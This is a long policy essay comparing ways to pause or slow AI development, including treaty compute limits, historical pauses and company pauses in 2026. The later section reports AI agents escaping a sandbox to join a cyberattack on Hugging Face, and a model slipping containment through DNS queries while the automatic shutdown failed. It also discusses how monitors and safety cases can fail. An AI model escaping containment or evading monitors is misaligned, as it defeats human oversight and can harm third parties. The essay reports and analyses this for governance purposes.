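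One of the plan's safety conditions, which forbids AI systems from improving AI systems, is almost the same as the first clause of the dated goal. Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 helping considerably with the development of GPT-5. By that standard, Anthropic already violates the condition, given how much of its research Claude now leads. A treaty with this condition would have to make companies stop something they already do, which is harder than forbidding something nobody has started.

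During the 20 years, countries would set up a commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They would also run a joint laboratory, which would share its results with members after showing that the results were safe. Scientists would develop ways to measure intelligence, starting by giving AI systems and remote workers the same tasks. Even the last phase of the plan would produce powerful AI under human control but no superintelligence, so year 20 could pass without anything changing.

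Miotti would also cap the computing power of each data centre, so that a country that broke the rules would need years to smuggle in enough chips. The cap would also make it harder to prepare for a race at the end of a fixed term.

The ban might fail much earlier. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, which examines how the plan would work in China, argues that states comply with treaties while it suits them. North Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could develop nuclear weapons, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority. China now depends on foreign markets and chips, but would lose less by leaving once it could make its own chips.

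Local officials might also undermine a pause by shielding a successful AI company from it. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution in 2013, governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors.

### Waiting for consensus

The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that stays in force until two conditions hold. Scientists must have reached a broad consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support going ahead. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the organisers' polling, in which 64%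 agreed and 5% supported the status quo.

The word "consensus" in the statement would be hard to apply. Suppose 85% of AI researchers think a method is safe, while the other 15%, including several of the most respected, think it would kill everyone. A company that wanted to proceed would call this a consensus, its opponents would disagree, and the statement doesn't specify who decides. It is also unclear which country's public has to agree if, for example, American voters are in favour and Indian voters are against.

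The condition about the public is still useful. Scientists could correctly agree that a method is safe without noticing or caring that it would leave its owners in charge of the world. Requiring public support, unlike a purely technical condition, gives people some protection against a harmful regime.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests a more precise, numerical test. Companies could develop more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, the level people accept for nuclear reactors. Government AI safety institutes would judge how close to losing control was too close. But nobody knows how to measure the risk to within a factor of ten, let alone at that level.

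The threshold may also be too strict. Alexander's guesses about other disasters come to about 0.5% a year, 250 times the 0.002% threshold. If safe superintelligence would remove most of that danger, a world that insisted on the threshold could keep waiting long after waiting had become the more dangerous choice.

### Limits on computing power and research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. Further training of models that exist when the treaty starts is limited to 10²³ operations.

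These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Someone could hide a cluster of 16 H100s, but even at full speed it would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

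If research on algorithms continued, the computation needed for a given ability would keep falling, and the limits would become less effective every year. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. A technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

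American and Chinese officials would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and a few hundred of them are probably critical.

This part of the draft is out of date because models can now do much to advance AI research. In 2025, the draft said that existing models did not obviously seem capable of this, and warned that once models were, a treaty would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. Interviewing 5,000 people would reveal much less about research done by copies of a model in a data centre than about research done by people. Inspectors could switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify, but governments might not let them if that meant switching off a large share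 of the world's AI chips.

### Who could lift the ban

The draft treaty has no end date. Its Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, must agree unanimously on any lasting change, so either country alone can keep the ban in place. Other members may attend a review conference every three years and propose amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them.

Scher and colleagues do not specify exact conditions for lifting the ban. They suggest that the alignment field should have a years-long record of solving its problems, with a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single project monitored by the whole world. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power.

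This avoids the main weakness of Finke's plan, under which a country that wants to race only has to refuse an extension. Here, the country would have to withdraw, giving 12 months' notice and handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips before it left. If it then worked towards superintelligence, other countries could sabotage or bomb its data centres.

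A small country might be made to dismantle its AI industry when it withdraws, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which Scher and colleagues mention, also had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it.

If nobody solves alignment, the ban stays by default. Scher and colleagues admit that this may not be practical. Leaders might have to weigh the danger that a hidden project will build superintelligence despite the ban against the danger of ending the ban and building it themselves. The draft has no rule for that decision, which leaders would probably have to make quickly and with poor information about the hidden project.

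Humans would do most of the alignment research during the ban. Scher and colleagues think that relying on AI to automate it would be "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be neither good enough nor trustworthy enough. This is their main disagreement with Plan A, under which AI development would continue slowly, over "maybe a decade or so", as Larsen told Axios. By the argument that late time is worth more, researchers under the ban would achieve less each year, because they would have weaker models to study and less help from AI. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance what level of capability is dangerous, so people who plan to stop just before it may stop too late.

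### The authoritarian risk

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a treaty like theirs, which would gather AI chips in a few places, monitor training runs and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence today, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and it might be impossible to remove them. To reduce the risk of abuse, they would keep the treaty's powers narrow, share them between countries and make their use transparent.

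Miotti gives a different answer in the Future of Life Institute interview, arguing that few people consider it totalitarian to ban building nuclear weapons in back gardens. He also argues that delaying controls makes the problem worse, because governments can control a dangerous technology with little surveillance while it exists in a few places, but would have to watch every home if it spread.

Both answers are reasonable on surveillance but barely address the power of the two governments in charge. The draft treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, and lets members use force as a last resort to stop them. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but its decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A third country would have good reason to fear that either might use the treaty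 as a pretext for an attack. Adding other countries to the council, as the draft allows, wouldn't fix this unless a member under review lost its vote.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The nuclear powers once paused testing with no agreed way to verify the pause. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to negotiate an end to nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union accepted a week later. The United States set 30 October as its last day of testing and ran as many atmospheric tests as it could in Nevada in the weeks before. Britain also stopped testing, and the Soviet Union stopped a few days into November.

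The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* describes the moratorium as informal, so no country was bound to continue it. It was supposed to give diplomats time to agree on a treaty, but they disagreed from the start about what had to come first. According to Time's 1958 report *The Atom*, the Soviet Union wanted everyone to stop testing immediately and forever, and to discuss inspection later.

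Talks continued through 1959 and 1960, as ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) recounts. The hardest problem was verifying that nobody was testing underground. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections because it feared that spies would discover it had exaggerated its nuclear strength, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023).

Meanwhile, people on both sides wanted to test again. Burr and Montford (2003) describe pressure on Eisenhower and then Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons. By July 1961, Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to a poll cited in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and Kennedy was already studying whether to resume.

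The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. It announced the decision on 31 August 1961, less than three weeks after work began on the Berlin Wall, and started the next day. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States tested underground on 15 September and in the atmosphere the following April. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*.

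The pause lasted 34 months. It ended because the diplomats had not agreed on a treaty that both sides could verify, and because either side could resume testing whenever weapons tests seemed more urgent than giving its diplomats more time. It is harder to judge how much the Berlin crisis contributed.

Finke warned about preparation under agreements with a known end date, but the nuclear test moratorium had no end date by 1961, and the Soviet Union still prepared to resume testing. Leaving the end date out of an AI treaty therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent preparation. Inspectors would also have to look for signs of it, such as unexplained stocks of chips or a finished plan for a huge training run.

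Fallout from the new tests alarmed the public, and in August 1963 the three countries finally signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty left underground tests legal, which removed most of the dispute over inspections. AI negotiators might similarly start with the largest data centres, which are easy to see, while they argue about how to check research. But smaller data centres would go unchecked in the meantime.

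### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

A second pause ended much better. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from very different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried about creating new diseases. The biochemist Paul Berg brought seven colleagues together in April 1974. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they called for a moratorium until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had developed ways to contain them. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

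About 150 scientists and some lawyers attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter. Its organisers had spent part of the pause preparing for it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to let most of the work proceed with safeguards that matched the risk.

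The participants set out four levels of containment. The lowest required researchers to wear laboratory coats and keep food and drink out of the laboratory. The highest required them to work behind air locks, in rooms kept at lower air pressure so that nothing would drift out, and to shower before leaving. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria and viruses that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. The participants expected specially built strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude.

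A few experiments remained off limits. Researchers were not to copy DNA that came from highly dangerous germs or contained toxin genes, or to make harmful products in more than ten litres of culture. The participants treated all these categories as provisional and recommended annual meetings to revise them.

The participants ended the pause because they had agreed on precautions that seemed strong enough despite how little they knew, though they had not shown that the research was safe. Berg and colleagues wrote that estimates of the risk would at first be "difficult and intuitive", and that nobody knew whether bacteria carrying genes from higher organisms could infect those organisms. Agreeing on precautions is easier than proving safety, and it was a reasonable condition for biologists, who had long experience of containing germs in laboratories, but nobody has comparable experience of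 containing something smarter than people.

### Dates, conditions and two old cases

Neither pause ended on a date set in advance, and in neither case had researchers removed the danger first. But the biologists knew roughly when they would have to decide and about what, and they could meet their condition themselves. The test moratorium depended on a treaty that either government could block, and neither government had a plan for what to do if the talks dragged on.

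This somewhat supports giving an AI treaty a series of scheduled decisions instead of an expiry date. The three-yearly conferences in the draft by Scher and colleagues could serve this purpose if governments had a specific question to answer at each one. The first question might be whether inspectors can find a hidden training run that one government has set up as a test. The second might be whether researchers can detect a model deliberately trained to deceive them. People would then know what to work on, and governments would find it harder to postpone that work until just before 2040.

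Asilomar is also a precedent for lifting restrictions in steps. Governments could raise the limit on training to 10²⁵ operations for approved methods while still banning the use of AI to improve AI. The draft already lets its technical body adjust the limits if neither the United States nor China objects. Governments could lower the limit again after a bad result, but they couldn't recall a stronger model once someone had stolen it, so they would need good security before each step.

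Two cases from other technologies can't support much more than that, and a different pair might suggest a different conclusion. Miotti cites the bans on human cloning and biological weapons, which he thinks have worked fairly well without anyone planning to lift them. The Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons ban on a huge scale, but hardly any government has used such weapons since.

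The DNA pause was also unusually easy. It lasted seven months, it covered only some experiments, and the new methods had no practical application yet, so hardly anyone lost money by waiting. AI has large profits and rival governments behind it, so the test moratorium is the closer comparison. That moratorium would have had to last about five times as long to match a pause from now until 2040. Governments were also able to recover from its failure and agree on a partial treaty within two years, but they might not get another chance to negotiate if an AI pause ended in an uncontrolled intelligence explosion.

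## Evidence from company pauses and simulated speed limits

Companies can also slow down without a treaty, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did so for a few weeks. Their pauses are evidence of how developers decide when to resume. Simulations give some idea of how much time such slowdowns gain.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox meant to keep them off the open internet. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, as Kahn recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

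*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it planned to release. Another reason for caution by then was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "Critical".

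During the pause, OpenAI cut risky research jobs off from the internet more thoroughly and extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitored work needs roughly 20% more computing power.

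OpenAI restarted research jobs one at a time as they met the new standard. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. It was also rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The new controls failed on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

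OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would restart after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system to look for others. It would not resume training the model that escaped. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes the company as saying it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

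OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, with no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

So OpenAI restarted when it judged that it had met a safety condition, not on a set date. But the company wrote the condition, decided for itself when it had met it, and needed only eleven days. The condition also mostly concerned whether a model could escape, which is much easier to test than whether it would try. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. A stricter judge would probably have extended the pause.

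### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown shortly before OpenAI's September pause, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face also suggested to him what more capable agents might do if they were no better aligned. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

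He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is the argument that late time is worth more than early time, and he thinks the late period has begun. But if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, reaching 2040 without it would require a ten-year delay, five to ten times as long as he asks for.

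Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Agreements between companies are harder, and Amodei says some would need government support because of legal obstacles. According to TechSpot, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors who agreed among themselves to wait until 2040 could expect many more such lawsuits.

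In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It includes his waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period.

Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on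 the post adds that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

Amodei still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He points to AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states developing it first, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, so his position depends on Anthropic's own opinion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and barely argues for it. The complaint is fair, because the case against stopping depends on that claim. If careful development still carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, AI's benefits would be a much weaker reason to continue.

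The argument about authoritarian states also depends on how quickly they could catch up. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which would allow only a short wait. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this understates the American advantage, which comes mainly from having about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI takes over more of the research, that computing power also supplies more of the researchers. The United States might then be able to slow down for a while and still speed up again faster than China. But the advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies couldn't, and both are more likely over fourteen years than over one.

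### Karpf's objection

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing essays by technology executives, grants that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that companies shouldn't set the pace of AI development. Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks all its proposals benefit Anthropic, and that it will revise them if they get in its way.

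Karpf is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He thinks an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the evaluators' relationship with Anthropic to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

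In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this by asking for a law requiring evaluators at every frontier company. That wouldn't satisfy Karpf, who also objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation. But evaluators have so far been willing to criticise the companies they examine. METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed a warning threshold, and helped find the vulnerabilities at OpenAI in October, though neither finding gave it any power to make a company stop.

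For a wait until 2040, the lack of power is the bigger problem. A company may well pause for eleven days after an embarrassing escape, or for six weeks while it improves its security. It is much less likely to hold back for a decade while investors and rivals press it to continue, so someone else would have to force it to. The US government is the most natural candidate, but President Trump said in September that the country is not going to be "putting on brakes", AsiaOne reports.

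### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff simulates how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Lifland used it to estimate how much Amodei's waiting period would delay two milestones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
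|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer. Lifland also makes two assumptions that favor the proposal, that the rule starts in January 2027 and that it applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models, so a company could keep improving the model it uses for research in small steps. Gould and Bostock used the same model as Lifland, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

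The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Suppose AI capability grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the best model researchers may use, and doubles every six months without any rule. Three doublings then take 18 months. With a two-month wait they take about three and a half months longer, and with a 14-day wait about four weeks longer. The total delay exceeds the waiting period because each model arrives late and then starts its own wait.

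The same example suggests that no waiting period would be long enough. Even if researchers could never use anything better than today's model, progress would continue at today's pace. The three doublings would take about five years instead of 18 months, so if they began in January 2027, they would finish around the beginning of 2032. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But the problem is real, because a rule that only stops research from speeding up still lets it continue at its present speed.

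In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by even less, a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company delayed one training run but kept improving its methods.

These delays are far shorter than a dated goal needs. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would move that to about March 2029, nearly eleven years short of 2040. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their present form wouldn't gain even the year or two he hopes for.

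But these measures have purposes besides delay. Anthropic used its six weeks partly to protect its model's weights, and if that prevents even one theft, it may be worth far more than three days of delay. Lifland also sees the 14-day trial as useful practice. A company that has never held back a finished model for two weeks will find it harder to hold one back for a year.

### Limiting computing power or requiring proof of safety

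People who agree that AI should slow down disagree about how. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks nobody yet knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one. Lifland and colleagues define it as controlling when AI above a given capability level gets built. Amodei's approach depends on conditions rather than dates, since he wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm it.

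The AI Futures Project favours a limit on computing power. Under the proposal by Larsen and Dean, companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check these disclosures. In their example, a company begins with 64% of its computing power going to research that makes AI more capable and 19% to customers. It then cuts the research share to 19%, raises the customer share to 51%, and gives more to safety work.

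A rough calculation shows why their 15% cap would gain only about a year. Going from 64% to 15% cuts the computing power for research a little more than fourfold. If the company's total doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then after about 13 months it has as much for research as it had before the cap. Unless governments also limited the supply of chips, keeping research at the reduced level until 2040 would require halving the cap every six months. After three years the cap would be below a quarter of a percent, which is effectively a ban.

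Auditors can check a cap without knowing how dangerous a model is. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every other way of slowing research needs the same disclosures as a cap. For example, a company could break a waiting period by running its new model on unmonitored chips, so someone has to know how all the chips are being used.

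The main alternative relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control, and halt development if it couldn't. Amodei prefers a similar approach, in which governments block models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. OpenAI has introduced its own safety cases since its pauses, as *Managing frontier AI risk* explains.

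This approach is appealing because the length of the wait depends on the danger. Leicht describes pacing as speeding up when people are comfortable with security and slowing down when progress threatens to overwhelm their institutions. If a company can't train its next model until auditors are satisfied, it has a very strong reason to make its models safer. A cap on computing power gives it no particular reason to do so, and holds back harmless research along with dangerous research.

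*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises two large problems with this kind of pacing. First, stopping dangerous deployments comes too late for some dangers, since a thief could steal a company's algorithms before the company built anything dangerous with them. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Second, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgements, under great pressure to let work continue, and companies might carry on as before with official approval.

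OpenAI's experience supports Westover on both points. In August the company described safeguards that it thought were good enough to resume much of its work, and a model got past them a month later. The monitors caught it, but the automatic shutdown failed, much like the brakes in Westover's comparison. These safeguards were for containment, which engineers can at least test by trying to break out. Alignment is harder to test, because a model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

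The choice between these approaches affects how to measure progress. A cap gains an estimated number of months, which a funder with a dated goal can count towards 2040. Safety cases might gain ten years if no company could satisfy the auditors, or nothing if every company satisfied them at once. Under a conditional goal, quick approval would be good news if the evidence was sound and a disaster if the auditors had given in to pressure, and nobody could tell which had happened from the date alone.

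Some safety measures reduce risk without delaying AI progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research early on, without cutting its capability research. AI becomes more capable on exactly the same schedule, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. In Gan's baseline, the best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on guesses about how productive safety research is. If the results are even roughly right, someone who counted only delay would give no credit to a measure that removed about a third of the risk.

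Westover objects to relying on safety cases now, which doesn't rule out using them later. Governments could cap computing power first and use the year this gains to find out what auditors can reliably judge. They might start with containment, requiring companies to show that outside experts can't get a model out of its sandbox and that the automatic shutdown works. The cap could stay until a comparable test for alignment existed, though governments would have to keep tightening it as companies bought more chips.
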